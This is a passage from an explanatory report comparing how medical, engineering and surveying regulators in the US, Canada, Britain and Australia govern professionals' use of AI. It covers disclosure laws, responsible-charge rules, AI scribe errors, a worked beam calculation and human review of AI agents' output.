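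New Mexico doctors who violate the policy may face anything from a letter of concern to the loss of their licence. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, failing to understand or oversee AI could count as unprofessional conduct. A doctor facing discipline could argue that a policy is not a regulation and that the board has to prove a breach of the Act, but few would want to risk their licence on that argument.

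The North Carolina Medical Board put its AI guidance in *Documentation* (2018), its position statement on medical records, which it amended in January 2026. The statement repeats the federation's passage on following and rejecting AI advice, including the awkward condition about the standard of care, but omits the remark that a good outcome is no excuse. Doctors may find an older part of the statement more useful. It says it is "not acceptable to blame" an electronic record system for failing to recommend a test, and the same reasoning plainly applies to an AI tool that misses something.

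As of January 2025, a binding regulation of the Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure, *30 Miss. Code. R. 2635-13.2*, listed "utilization of Artificial Intelligence" among complementary, alternative and regenerative therapies, alongside stem cell therapy and intravenous hydration. The category covers methods of diagnosis or treatment that are not acknowledged to be conventional. AI is hard to call unconventional when, by June 2026, 81% of physicians in a national survey cited by Sherman were using it. An AI scribe that only takes notes probably falls outside the definition, since it neither diagnoses nor treats.

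The Oregon Medical Board is more enthusiastic. Its *Artificial/Augmented Intelligence* predicts that AI "will undoubtedly advance the standard of care" and that doctors who carefully adopt it will be more accurate than those who don't. If so, doctors may eventually have to use AI, as Alabama's bar predicts for lawyers. The FSMB hinted at this too when it warned that underrating AI may keep doctors from using tools that help their patients.

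### The AMA, Britain and Australia

The American Medical Association's policy is mostly about who should be liable when AI causes harm. Since 2019 the association has held that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. If a hospital or insurer forces doctors to use a tool and so prevents them from reducing the risk, whoever gave the order should be liable. The association also says that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance. In principles from November 2023, it added that doctors as well as patients should be told when AI directly affects care. Doctors need to be told because AI may be part of software they already use.

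Britain's General Medical Council, which registers doctors and sets their professional standards, has relied on its general code, *Good medical practice*, to cover AI. Doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI, must work within their competence and must keep accurate records. Alabama takes the same approach to lawyers, and it has the same drawback. Doctors must work out from general duties whether to ask permission before switching on an AI scribe.

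Ahpra, which regulates Australia's health professions together with their national boards, published guidance in 2024. At a minimum, practitioners should read an AI tool's product information, including how the developer trained and tested it, what it is for and where not to use it. This is a better rule than the federation's because doctors can follow it quickly and a board can check whether they did, though it still depends on developers writing honest product information.

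Ahpra also expects doctors to tell patients more about some uses of AI than others. A doctor using AI to help read a scan need not explain the technology, but one who records a consultation should explain what happens to the recording and get informed consent, ideally noting the answer in the patient's medical record. Recording a private conversation without consent can be a crime in parts of Australia.

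A small number of Canadian doctors have been asking for this kind of detail. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* analysed 46 AI-related requests for advice that doctors made to the Canadian Medical Protective Association, their main legal defence body, in 2023 and 2024. Family medicine accounted for 40 of them. These figures leave out doctors who never thought to ask.

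### Laws on telling patients

Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* pointed out that legislators did not specify how. Practitioners may use AI this way if they act within their licence, no other law forbids the use, and they review all AI-created records in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards. Violations can lead to financial penalties and suspension of the doctor's licence, according to *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, written for doctors by the malpractice insurer TMLT.

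A broader Texas law, House Bill 149, fills in some of the details. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* explains that the disclosure must be clear and conspicuous and must reach the patient by the date of first treatment, except in an emergency. A clinic could probably meet these requirements with a well-written intake form, though patients might not take it in among the other forms.

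California's Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030), in force since January 2025, requires a disclaimer when a practice uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information, according to Inside Privacy's *California Enacts Health AI Bill and Protections for Neural Data*. The practice must also tell patients how to reach a human. The Medical Board of California (2026) confirmed that these requirements apply to physicians' offices. Appointment reminders and bills are exempt because they contain no clinical information.

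Pluribus News reported that the disclaimer is not required if a licensed provider has reviewed the message. The bill's sponsor, Lisa Calderon, argued that "patients should be aware of who they are communicating with". The exemption fits that aim if a reviewed message really is the doctor's own, and it gives clinics a reason to have a provider read messages before they are sent. But a doctor clearing 40 AI-drafted replies at the end of the day may spend only a few seconds on each, and however careful the review, the patient will see a message from their doctor with no mention of AI. The New Mexico board's policy gives doctors no such exemption.

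A separate California law, AB 489, deals with AI tools that pose as licensed clinicians. It took effect in January 2026, according to *State Member Board Briefs*.

### An AI scribe writes the note

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Suppose a patient comes in about knee pain. While the doctor examines the knee, the patient mentions some chest tightness when climbing stairs and says they stopped taking their blood pressure pills last month. The scribe's draft describes the knee well, but it leaves out the chest tightness, lists the pills as current and records a normal heart examination that never took place.

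Under the FSMB policy and Ahpra's guidance, doctors should get the patient's agreement before recording. California's criminal law also generally forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents. Asking the patient and noting the answer gives stronger evidence of agreement than a sign in the waiting room. If the patient refuses, the doctor should type the note instead of recording the conversation.

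In North Carolina it is "incumbent upon the licensee" to ensure that AI-assisted notes are accurate, and the North Carolina Medical Board also requires a record of the medicines the patient actually takes. After the visit, the doctor therefore has to correct the entry for the pills, delete the invented examination and add the chest tightness. Leaving out the chest tightness is the most dangerous of the three errors, and the hardest to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. To notice it, the doctor has to remember what the patient said, and may have forgotten after seeing twenty more patients. The boards in North Carolina and New Mexico do not tell doctors to compare the draft with the recording.

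Once signed, an AI-drafted note is the doctor's own and carries their "exposure", as Sherman put it. If the note records a normal heart examination and no warning symptoms, and the patient has a heart attack the following week, the doctor will have to explain why they signed it. State boards disciplined doctors for poor records well before AI scribes arrived. According to the FSMB, failure to keep adequate records was the basis for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019. Sherman suggests that boards consider asking for a record of what the tool produced and what the human changed. This would help an investigator distinguish a doctor who missed one error from one who never edited anything.

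States differ on what a doctor must tell patients about an AI scribe. In New Mexico, the doctor must explain its role and limits. In Texas, the diagnostic disclosure rule may not cover pure transcription, but the broader law probably does. California's AB 3030 does not cover a note that stays in the chart, but it does cover a visit summary that the scribe writes for the patient, unless a licensed provider reviews it first.

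Many AI scribes do more than transcribe. If a scribe adds "likely osteoarthritis, consider an X-ray", it is giving clinical advice, and the doctor needs a reason for accepting or rejecting it. In California, that line may also bring the scribe under a new law.

### California's law on clinical judgment

Governor Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI decision support informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. California's medical boards have jurisdiction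 over physicians who violate the law.

Documentation is exempt as long as it "does not involve the application of professional judgment". A scribe that writes down what people said should qualify, but one that proposes a diagnosis looks much more like decision support. The law defines decision support as AI whose predictions, recommendations or analysis aid decisions on diagnosis, treatment or timing of care. It is less clear how the ban on independent performance applies to an agent such as UpDoc, which changes insulin doses within limits a clinician has set. That depends on whether changes made within preset limits count as independent.

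The bill was originally much stronger. The version history in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) shows that a draft required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output and that a professional "exercises" judgment when approving one. Legislators changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise", reduced the duty to reasonable steps, and then removed the ban on decisions based solely on AI. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) described the result as "Empowering doctors to make the final call". That description is fair, but a doctor who approves every recommendation without reading it still has the ability to make the call and hasn't used it. The hospital may have complied fully in that case, leaving only the doctor to answer for the result.

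### Who chose the tool?

Doctors object that they are taking the blame for software they did not choose. *Governing AI for Mental Health* observes that clinicians in hospitals and clinics have limited control over the technology they must use, and may not even know which AI tools are in the records system. Doctors can't study a tool's training data if they don't know the tool is there. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, told a Stanford audience in May 2024 that the federation had created a new duty and made the physician "solely liable" for harm, as Payne reported. The association wanted shared liability. It has also argued that putting liability on physicians endangers AI adoption, according to TechTarget.

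Ehrenfeld overstated what the federation wrote. It called doctors "ultimately responsible", which doesn't mean "solely liable", and it told hospitals to train doctors, share performance data and review their tools. Courts, not medical boards, decide who pays damages, and they can hold a hospital liable alongside the doctor. Cohen told Payne that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. But when it comes to discipline, Ehrenfeld's complaint is close to the truth, because the boards can discipline the doctor and not the hospital.

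Hospitals object to being held responsible for a doctor's thinking. Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, argued for the California Hospital Association that the draft bill would make the institution responsible for "something that only the individual practitioner can actually do or fail to do". Doctors don't choose the hospital's scanners either, but they are still responsible for how they act on the images. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) records that the association took a neutral position on the bill after it was amended.

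Farouk is right about judgment, but the argument covers only part of what goes wrong. A hospital decides which tool to buy, whether to test it on local patients, how many alerts it sends and how long a doctor has to read a draft. The individual doctor usually controls none of these. A regulator can also write duties for these decisions and inspect whether hospitals meet them. England's health service has long required organisations that deploy clinical software to assess the software's risks themselves and name a qualified clinician to oversee that work. The AMA's position on forced use therefore seems about right. The more a hospital takes the choice away from the doctor, the more of the responsibility it should carry.

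California has gone part of the way with Senate Bill 503, which also takes effect in January 2027. Developers and the facilities that deploy decision support must make reasonable efforts to identify biased systems and reduce the harm. Developers must also document a system's intended uses, the kinds of data they trained it on, how they evaluated it and its known risks of bias. In *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome this, because developers have generally been unwilling to share the information. If hospitals pass the documents on to doctors, the federation's demand that doctors understand their tools would also be more realistic.

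A companion bill, AB 2575, would have barred employers from retaliating against doctors and other workers solely for overriding or relying on the software's output, although workers would still have had to meet the standard of care (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The California Hospital Association opposed the bill (*AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*). Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he did so because the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards that the office lacks the expertise to judge.

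The veto also blocked a provision on lawsuits that the governor's message did not mention. California already bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to CalMatters, AB 2575 would also have barred the defence that a clinician's failure to override the software broke the chain of responsibility. A hospital or developer in California can therefore still try to escape liability by arguing that the doctor should have caught the mistake.

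## What the rules require of engineers

An engineer's seal already identifies who is responsible for a design, so engineering bodies have argued less than medical ones about who is to blame for AI errors. They have concentrated on what the engineer must do before applying the seal. American boards have mostly issued short advisory documents, while Canadian regulators ask for more checking and much more paperwork.

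### The NCEES statement, clause by clause

Position Statement 6.10, which NCEES adopted in 2025, is the closest thing American engineers have to a national text on AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors to the state's licensees, reprints the statement in full, which is about a page long.

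Clause A covers responsible charge. Licensed professionals keep "ultimate responsibility for decisions", must ensure that AI output meets professional standards and regulatory requirements, and must oversee and validate "all critical processes", a term the council did not define. Engineers also must not use AI to work outside their competence. This is probably the most useful rule in the statement. A civil engineer who has never designed a sprinkler system can now get a plausible design in minutes, but would struggle to spot its errors. Without the ban, that engineer might argue that the software supplied the missing knowledge.

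Under clause B, engineers should keep up with what AI can do in their field, and the council calls continuing education essential.

Clause C requires engineers to critically assess AI output and perform "independent checks" before using it. The council did not say what the checks must be independent of. They should at least be independent of the tool, because an engineer who asks a chatbot to recheck its own calculation may get the same mistake twice. Independence could also mean using a second engineer, though the clause does not require one. AI results should also be verifiable, with clear documentation of the methods, data sources and assumptions behind them. An engineer can document the calculation itself by recording the loads, the formula and the building code provision, but usually cannot document the data a commercial language model learned from, because developers rarely publish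 it.

Clause D deals with privacy and bias. Bias can affect structural work, since a model trained mostly on soil data from one region could mislead an engineer designing foundations in another.

In clause E, the council asked its member boards to develop "specific guidelines or rules" on AI. It depends on the boards for this because only they can enforce rules. NCEES's *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025) records AI workshops at the August 2025 annual meeting, which drew delegates from 67 of the 69 boards. But the council has been slow to offer the boards a rule to copy. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists 13 motions for the August meeting from the legislative guidelines committee, which maintains the model law and model rules, and none of them concerns AI.

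### Three states, three responses

Texas acted before the council did. After many inquiries from licensees, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors approved its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). The board treated AI as another software tool and attached three caveats, each tied to an existing rule. Engineers should review AI output to ensure that it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles. They should not use AI on a project for which they lack established competence, and they should know how the software stores client data. The board concluded that its rules "adequately address" AI for now, and Alabama's bar reached the same view about lawyers. The Texas standard is less demanding than the NCEES statement, because an engineer can review a calculation by reading it through,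 without checking it independently.

North Carolina went much further in July 2025. The state engineering board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Engineers may give the AI only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. They must also keep comprehensive records of data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the tool and validation procedures, in a form that supports their claim to have been in responsible charge.

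The reproduction test works well for ordinary calculations. It excludes engineers who could not have done the work themselves and lets the rest use conventional software for the check. It works less well when AI searches thousands of possible roof truss layouts and proposes the lightest. An engineer can confirm that the chosen truss is safe but could not repeat the search without a similar program. Although the board did not say so, it presumably cares whether the truss is safe and not whether a lighter one exists.

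The legal force of these guidelines is a little unclear, because the board wrote "shall" in some places and "should" in others and issued the guidelines without amending its rules. But the underlying rule on responsible charge binds every licensed engineer and firm in the state, as Eben noted. An engineer who has kept no records will therefore struggle to defend a sealed design, whatever the status of the guidelines.

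The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors has so far only forwarded the NCEES statement to its licensees. In its letter of 23 January 2026, the board wrote that the statement "has not been adopted into Idaho law or rule". It sent the statement because of a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to produce plans and technical analyses, and it expects that more guidance or regulation may follow. An Idaho engineer who ignores the statement breaks no rule, but sealing a bad AI-generated design would still breach the ordinary rules.

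California's engineering board was still following legislation on AI in the summer of 2026. The July agenda of the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (2026) included two bills on AI and automated decisions, one about utility infrastructure and the other about state agencies. The agenda's two new rulemaking proposals concerned geologists' qualifications and disciplinary orders.

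### What Canada adds

Canadian provinces license engineers through regulators that also write practice standards. British Columbia's regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, published the advisory *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* in 2024, and Ontario's regulator has since adopted it as a guideline. The advisory builds on quality-management bylaws that already bind engineers in British Columbia, so much of it has more force than advice.

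One bylaw requires engineers to document a risk assessment for all professional work, identifying what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. For AI, the regulator suggests asking whether anyone can fully verify the output before acting on it, whether the vendor has validated the tool, and whether the engineer could have reached the same result by conventional methods. If the assessment shows that the work is high-risk, a separate engineer must review it. None of the American documents requires this review.

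Engineers in British Columbia must also document their checks. For AI, that may mean noting the version of the tool, running it on a range of test cases, and recording its inputs and outputs. They must keep project records for at least ten years. An engineer who uses AI to tidy the grammar of a report may not need to record it, but one who uses AI to generate results or make design decisions must document it as thoroughly as their own calculations.

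Two parts of the advisory fit chatbots poorly. The regulator distinguishes static AI, which does not change after training, from dynamic AI, which keeps learning and may need validation at every use. It says static AI gives identical outputs for identical inputs. But most chatbots pick their words with some randomness, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. An engineer who relied on the "static" label could validate a chatbot once and wrongly assume that the result would hold. The regulator also says that engineers should not rely on AI for projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the "processes and reasoning" behind the output. Nobody can fully trace how a large language model reached an answer, so a strict reading would rule out chatbots for most structural work.

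Alberta's engineering regulator, APEGA, takes a simpler approach in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). Engineers should treat AI results "no differently than results from software, calculators, or lookup tables", and must confirm that they are accurate and appropriate. The comparison is easy to remember but slightly dangerous, because years of correct answers are a good reason to trust a calculator, while a chatbot that has been right fifty times can still invent a value on the next question.

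Newfoundland and Labrador has the most up-to-date and practical version, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), which the provincial regulator's board approved in May. The evidence an engineer must be able to show depends on the tool. For a model built in-house, the engineer must show where the data came from, how the data and outputs were verified, and how a qualified professional reviewed and applied the results. For a commercial language model, the regulator accepts that the training data is usually secret. The engineer must instead show that the vendor is reputable and the tool suits the task, document any sources the tool looked up, and make up for the missing information with closer review. This solves the problem with British Columbia's requirement that engineers understand the tool, because an engineer can test an answer without knowing how the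 model produced it.

The guideline also requires engineers to test tools on problems with known answers, keep auditable records and tell clients when AI materially influences a deliverable. Engineers who don't follow it could be disciplined, and blaming the software is no defence. The guideline is weakest on verification. Engineers must verify AI output independently by "traditional methods or professional judgment", and the second option could amount to looking at a drawing and deciding that it seems right. The regulator applies a stricter standard in one of its own examples, where it approves of using AI to optimise a structural design if the engineer then manually verifies the result against building codes and practice standards.

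### The societies and the case of Engineer A

ASCE (2024) adopted Policy Statement 573 in July 2024, and its main point is that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement or "be held accountable". The society did not explain how an engineer should check AI output, so the statement is more useful in arguments with a cost-cutting client than in everyday engineering work. Certification bodies are adopting AI policies too. The Council of Engineering and Scientific Specialty Boards approved one in March 2026 that stresses transparency, accountability and verifiability, according to Missouri S&T's *Engineering certification board adopts AI and ethics policies* (2026).

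NSPE has given engineers more concrete guidance in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a case study in which its Board of Ethical Review applies the society's ethics code. The newsletter PE Matters (2025) announced the case in September 2025.

Engineer A is an experienced environmental engineer, and the mentor who used to review A's drafts has just retired. A client asks A to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to prepare plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. A uses unfamiliar AI software for both. A checks the report's key facts against journal articles and searches it for copied phrases, but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client likes the report, though it reads as if two people wrote it. The client also finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

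The ethics board found the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text about as thoroughly as one would check an intern's draft. But A had left out technical citations and had put the client's private information into the AI without permission. The board called the latter "tantamount to placing the Client's private information in the public domain", apparently because the software was open-source. That confuses access to the program with access to the data entered into it. Anyone can inspect and run an open-source program, and an engineer who runs it on an office computer need not share any data. The board's conclusion makes sense if A used a public website.

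Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but sealing them without maintaining responsible charge was. The board compared using AI to directing an intern. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the recommendations, understand the results, and accept them only when satisfied that they meet professional standards. The board drew on two of its older cases. In 1990 it had allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design. In 1998 it had considered a CD-ROM whose advertisement told engineers they could design a highway by pointing and clicking, even if they had never designed one. It found that offering design services on that basis was unethical, because technology must never replace engineering judgement.

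The board contradicted itself on disclosure. It wrote in its discussion that AI shaped both documents so much that the duty to give credit for engineering work warranted telling the client. But it concluded that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose AI use unless the contract required it. Engineers will probably follow the conclusion because it answers the question directly, though the board also advised them to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

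The decision also seems inconsistent about responsible charge. NSPE repeats its view that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough, yet it found that Engineer A's report met the requirement mainly because A thoroughly reviewed the AI's draft. The best way to reconcile the two is that A had also monitored the site for over a year, supplied the information and guided the draft. An engineer who was less involved may not get the same result.

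### A binding standard for surveyors

Most engineering bodies have avoided writing detailed, mandatory rules, but the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which regulates surveyors rather than engineers, has written them. Its members' work includes valuing property, inspecting buildings and managing construction costs. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has applied to all members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026 (RICS, 2026). Members must comply with every requirement that uses the word "must", and RICS takes the standard into account in disciplinary cases.

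The standard covers AI output that has a material impact on a surveying service, such as a summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report. Before using such a tool, a firm must record in writing why AI is the most appropriate choice. It must question the supplier in writing, keep a register of its AI systems, and update a separate register of risks at least every quarter. It must also tell clients in writing, in advance, when and why it will use AI. A named, qualified surveyor must then accept responsibility for a written decision on whether the output is reliable, which must include any assumptions and concerns.

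For automated or high-volume work, firms may check random samples at regular intervals instead of assessing every output. The ABA's contract example also allows sampling, but the lawyer tests the tool before relying on it. Repeated sampling is safer because it can catch a tool that gets worse after an update. Pullinger and Rowlands did not set a sample size.

A disciplinary panel can easily check whether a firm has these documents, which is an advantage over vague duties to use judgement. The panel would find it much harder to tell whether anyone thought carefully while filling them in, since a busy surveyor could paste the same paragraph about reliability into every file. A two-person firm may also find the registers a heavy burden.

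### Sealing an AI-drafted beam calculation

Suppose an AI tool drafts the calculation for a steel floor beam. The beam spans 8 metres between two supports and carries a strip of floor 3 metres wide. The tool assumes that the floor itself weighs 2 kilonewtons per square metre and that people and furniture add another 2, a plausible figure for a flat. Each metre of beam therefore carries 4 × 3 = 12 kilonewtons. The greatest bending moment, which measures how hard the load is trying to bend the beam, equals the load per metre times the square of the span, divided by eight. That gives 12 × 8² ÷ 8 = 96 kilonewton-metres, and the tool picks a beam to suit. (A real calculation would also include safety factors.)

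The arithmetic is correct, but the architect's latest drawings show a gym on that floor. If the building code requires an allowance of 5 kilonewtons per square metre for a gym, the beam carries 21 kilonewtons per metre and the bending moment is 168 kilonewton-metres, 75% more than the tool calculated. An engineer who only repeats the calculation with the draft's inputs will get 96 kilonewton-metres again and find nothing wrong.

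The engineer's duties begin before the tool drafts anything. Under the NCEES statement, the engineer must be competent in structural design. Under NSPE's interpretation of responsible charge, they must also have taken part from the start, by deciding where the beam goes, what it supports and which loads apply. If a contractor brings a finished AI calculation and asks for a seal, careful checking is not enough under NSPE's interpretation. The engineer would have to take over the design and make those decisions again.

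Next, the engineer checks the inputs by comparing the span and floor use with the current drawings and looking up the required load in the code itself. These checks, which reveal the gym, would have to happen before the AI runs under North Carolina's rule on verified data. The engineer then calculates the bending moment separately, by hand or with conventional software, and confirms that the beam will not fail in shear, sag too much or buckle sideways. The engineer also checks the connections at each end. If the draft cites a code provision, the engineer should read it, since language models can invent clause numbers as well as court cases.

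Before sealing the calculation, an engineer in North Carolina or British Columbia would also save the inputs, the AI output and the checks. In British Columbia, a second engineer would have to review the work if the risk assessment rated it high-risk. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the client would have to know that AI had materially influenced the design. The Texas board asks for none of these steps.

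Checking the AI's work on one beam means repeating most of it, so the AI saves little beyond typing. Using the AI is more tempting for a building with 400 beams, but the NCEES statement has no equivalent of the surveyors' sampling rule. A sensible compromise is for the AI to prepare the inputs for conventional structural software, which always gives the same results for the same inputs. The engineer can then check all the inputs and work through a few of the results by hand. Engineers already use that software for large buildings, and this method limits the AI to work that a person can realistically check.

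### Engineers without a licence

Much engineering work does not require a seal. The NCEES model law's definition of engineering includes products, machines and systems that could affect public safety, but the exemption for manufacturers' staff leaves many of their designers outside the boards' authority. Some workplaces have no licensed engineers. A motion that NCEES published in June 2026 would let trainees count experience under a licensed mentor, because some have no licensed supervisor in their own organisation.

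An engineer who uses AI to design a bracket for a car seat may therefore fall outside both the NCEES statement and the state guidelines. The manufacturer can still test the seat, safety regulators can order a recall, and an injured passenger can sue. But these safeguards apply to the product and the company, and often work only after something has gone wrong, while no licensing body checks whether the engineer understood the calculation.

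NSPE wants part of this group, the people who "design, develop, deploy, or oversee" AI systems with a direct impact on public safety, to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. The original version of this position, which NSPE (2023) adopted in September 2023, did not include people who deploy AI. Adding them matters because a utility that installs someone else's AI to control a power grid can cause as much harm as the developer.

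The proposal has problems. A society of licensed engineers benefits when more people need licences, and the current exams are a poor test of whether someone can build safe AI. NCEES lists seven versions of its fundamentals exam, in fields such as civil, chemical and mechanical engineering, and none is devoted to AI. The proposal also may not cover the car-seat engineer, who uses a general chatbot and does not build or run a safety system. APEGA has taken a smaller step that needs no new law. In Alberta, licensed engineers who develop AI products must authenticate and validate them like any other professional work, though unlicensed colleagues on the same team need not.

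## The three sets of rules compared on the same cases

Lawyers, doctors and engineers all have to answer for work they do with AI. Their rules differ more in what a professional must do beforehand. The differences are easiest to see by asking the same questions of each rule and then applying it to the same mistake. Writing on the subject tends to cover only one profession. *Understanding the Duty of Competence for Attorneys Using Generative AI* (Conley, 2025) brings together guidance from American bar associations, while *Leading Through AI Risk* (ACEC Research Institute, 2026) covers engineering firms.

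### Six questions for any rule

The comparison starts with who can punish a breach, because a "should" from the body that controls the licence may matter more than a "must" from a society. The second question is what the user has to know, and whether that means knowing the tool or the subject. The third is what the output must be checked against, who must check it and by when. The last three are what the professional must record, whom they must tell and what they may not delegate. If a document doesn't cover a question, the entry should be "silent" rather than a guess at what a sensible person would do.

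| Question | Law | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| How binding is it? | Ethics opinions are advisory. New York's court rule is binding, as is California's statute from January 2027 | The national policy is advisory. Statutes in Texas and California are binding | The NCEES statement is advisory. State rules on responsible charge are binding |
| What must the user know? | What the tool can and cannot do, to a reasonable level | Nationally, the tool's design, training data and outputs. In New Mexico, the basics | The subject, well enough to be competent without AI, and the tool's limits |
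| What must the user check? | Enough for the task, and every citation in a court filing | AI-written records, for accuracy. AI advice, well enough to give a reason for following it | Results, independently. In North Carolina, well enough to reproduce them without AI |
| What must the user record? | Usually nothing specific. Alabama recommends a log | How the doctor used the output, and the reason for any departure from it | Methods, data sources and assumptions. North Carolina adds inputs, outputs and validation |
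| Whom must the user tell? | The client, depending on the circumstances. In California, also the court from 2027 | The patient, under the national policy and some state laws | Usually nobody in the United States. The client, in Newfoundland and Labrador |
| What may the user not delegate? | Legal judgement | Clinical judgement | Engineering judgement and control of the work |

The table combines documents from several places, so no single professional is covered by every document in a column. The documents from any one state usually leave some of the table's questions unanswered. For example, the New Mexico Medical Board does not tell doctors how to check what the AI produces, and the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors does not tell engineers whether to record their review or inform the client.

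All three professions reserve judgement for the human, which is hard to enforce because exercising judgement leaves little evidence. Conley reads the bar guidance as requiring lawyers to retain "cognitive agency", which roughly means doing their own thinking. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors has a more testable requirement, that engineers should "be capable of answering questions" about the decisions in their work. A board can ask those questions at a hearing. The same test would suit lawyers and doctors. It would catch many people who had approved something without reading it, though perhaps not those who read it afterwards to prepare for the hearing.

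### A confident false reference

Suppose an AI tool cites a source that does not exist. A lawyer gets an appeal decision on when a landlord may evict a tenant. A doctor gets a specialist society's guideline on dosing a drug for patients with weak kidneys. An engineer gets a building-code clause that sets the snow load on a roof at 1 kilonewton per square metre, when the real code requires 1.5.

The lawyer has the clearest instructions if the reference is going into a court paper. New York lawyers must ensure that the paper contains no fabricated cases, and in California an attorney responsible for the filing will have to verify each citation personally. According to the New York State Bar Association's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), a single AI-generated falsehood in a filing can lead to sanctions, an order to pay fees, or discipline. Individual judges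 may add their own AI rules. The Alabama State Bar recommends looking up every AI-generated citation in Westlaw, Lexis or a comparable database. An invented decision is a problem under all of these rules even if the legal point is correct and real cases support it.

For a letter to the client, however, the lawyer's only guide in most states is the ABA's "appropriate" degree of review. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is broader and calls for lawyers to apply their own judgement to all AI output they use in providing legal services, but it is only guidance.

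The FSMB holds doctors responsible for "ensuring accuracy and veracity of evidence-based conclusions", but doesn't give them a method, such as opening the guideline. Doctors need a reason for following the AI's advice, but believing that the invented guideline is real gives them one. Telling the patient about the AI doesn't help, because the patient can't be expected to recognize a fake guideline. If the dose is right, the doctor can defend it on other grounds, and probably nobody will learn that the guideline was invented.

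The false clause gives the engineer the wrong snow load, so the roof will be designed for two-thirds of the required load. A Texas engineer who reads the output may accept the figure because it looks plausible. The NCEES statement calls for documentation of data sources, but an engineer could nominally satisfy that by copying out the clause number. North Carolina's rule on verified data doesn't cover the clause, because it applies to what the engineer gives the AI and the clause came from the AI. The state's reproduction test catches the error only if the engineer looks up the snow load independently.

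The English court's rule in *Ayinde*, which names the sources a lawyer must check, would work better for all three professions. A medical board could similarly tell doctors to open the guideline on the issuing society's website, and an engineering board could tell engineers to read the clause in the current code. Either check would normally take a few minutes.

### An agent's finished work

Suppose an AI agent works through a long task overnight and the professional sees only the result. The lawyer's agent has searched 20,000 documents for a lawsuit and marked 300 as relevant. The doctor's agent has handled 600 requests to renew prescriptions, approving 540 and leaving 60 for the doctor. The engineer's agent has designed the frame of a six-storey building and produced drawings for the engineer to seal.

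In North Carolina the engineer can't properly seal those drawings, however good they are. NCDOT (2026) summarises the state's binding rule as saying that engineers must have authority over both the work in progress and the final work, and use it "throughout development of work". The board's AI guidelines add that the engineer should be directly involved in supervising both. An engineer could instead stop the agent at set points, such as after it lays out the columns and after it calculates the loads, and approve each stage before the next begins. That would probably satisfy the rule if the engineer had also set the agent's task, though the guidelines don't mention agents. The Texas board's AI opinion mentions only reviewing outputs, but the state's general rules on sealing still apply.

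The Alabama State Bar recommends that lawyers have a documented human checkpoint before an agent takes any action, keep a written list of what it may do alone, and regularly audit its activity logs. A lawyer who reviews the 300 documents in the morning has met the first recommendation, because nothing has left the office yet.

The State Bar of California's guidance does not settle whether a lawyer must read the 19,700 rejected documents. It makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Each rejection is arguably a decision, which would mean reading all 20,000 documents. But the guidance also calls for oversight "sufficient to ensure that professional judgment remains with the lawyer", increasing with the agent's autonomy, and a lawyer could reasonably take that to allow sampling.

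Some AI work is used before anyone reviews it. In February 2026 the Oregon State Bar considered whether law firms may use agents that deal with prospective clients on their own. It answered "Yes, qualified", according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). A prospective client may therefore act on what the agent said before any lawyer has seen the conversation.

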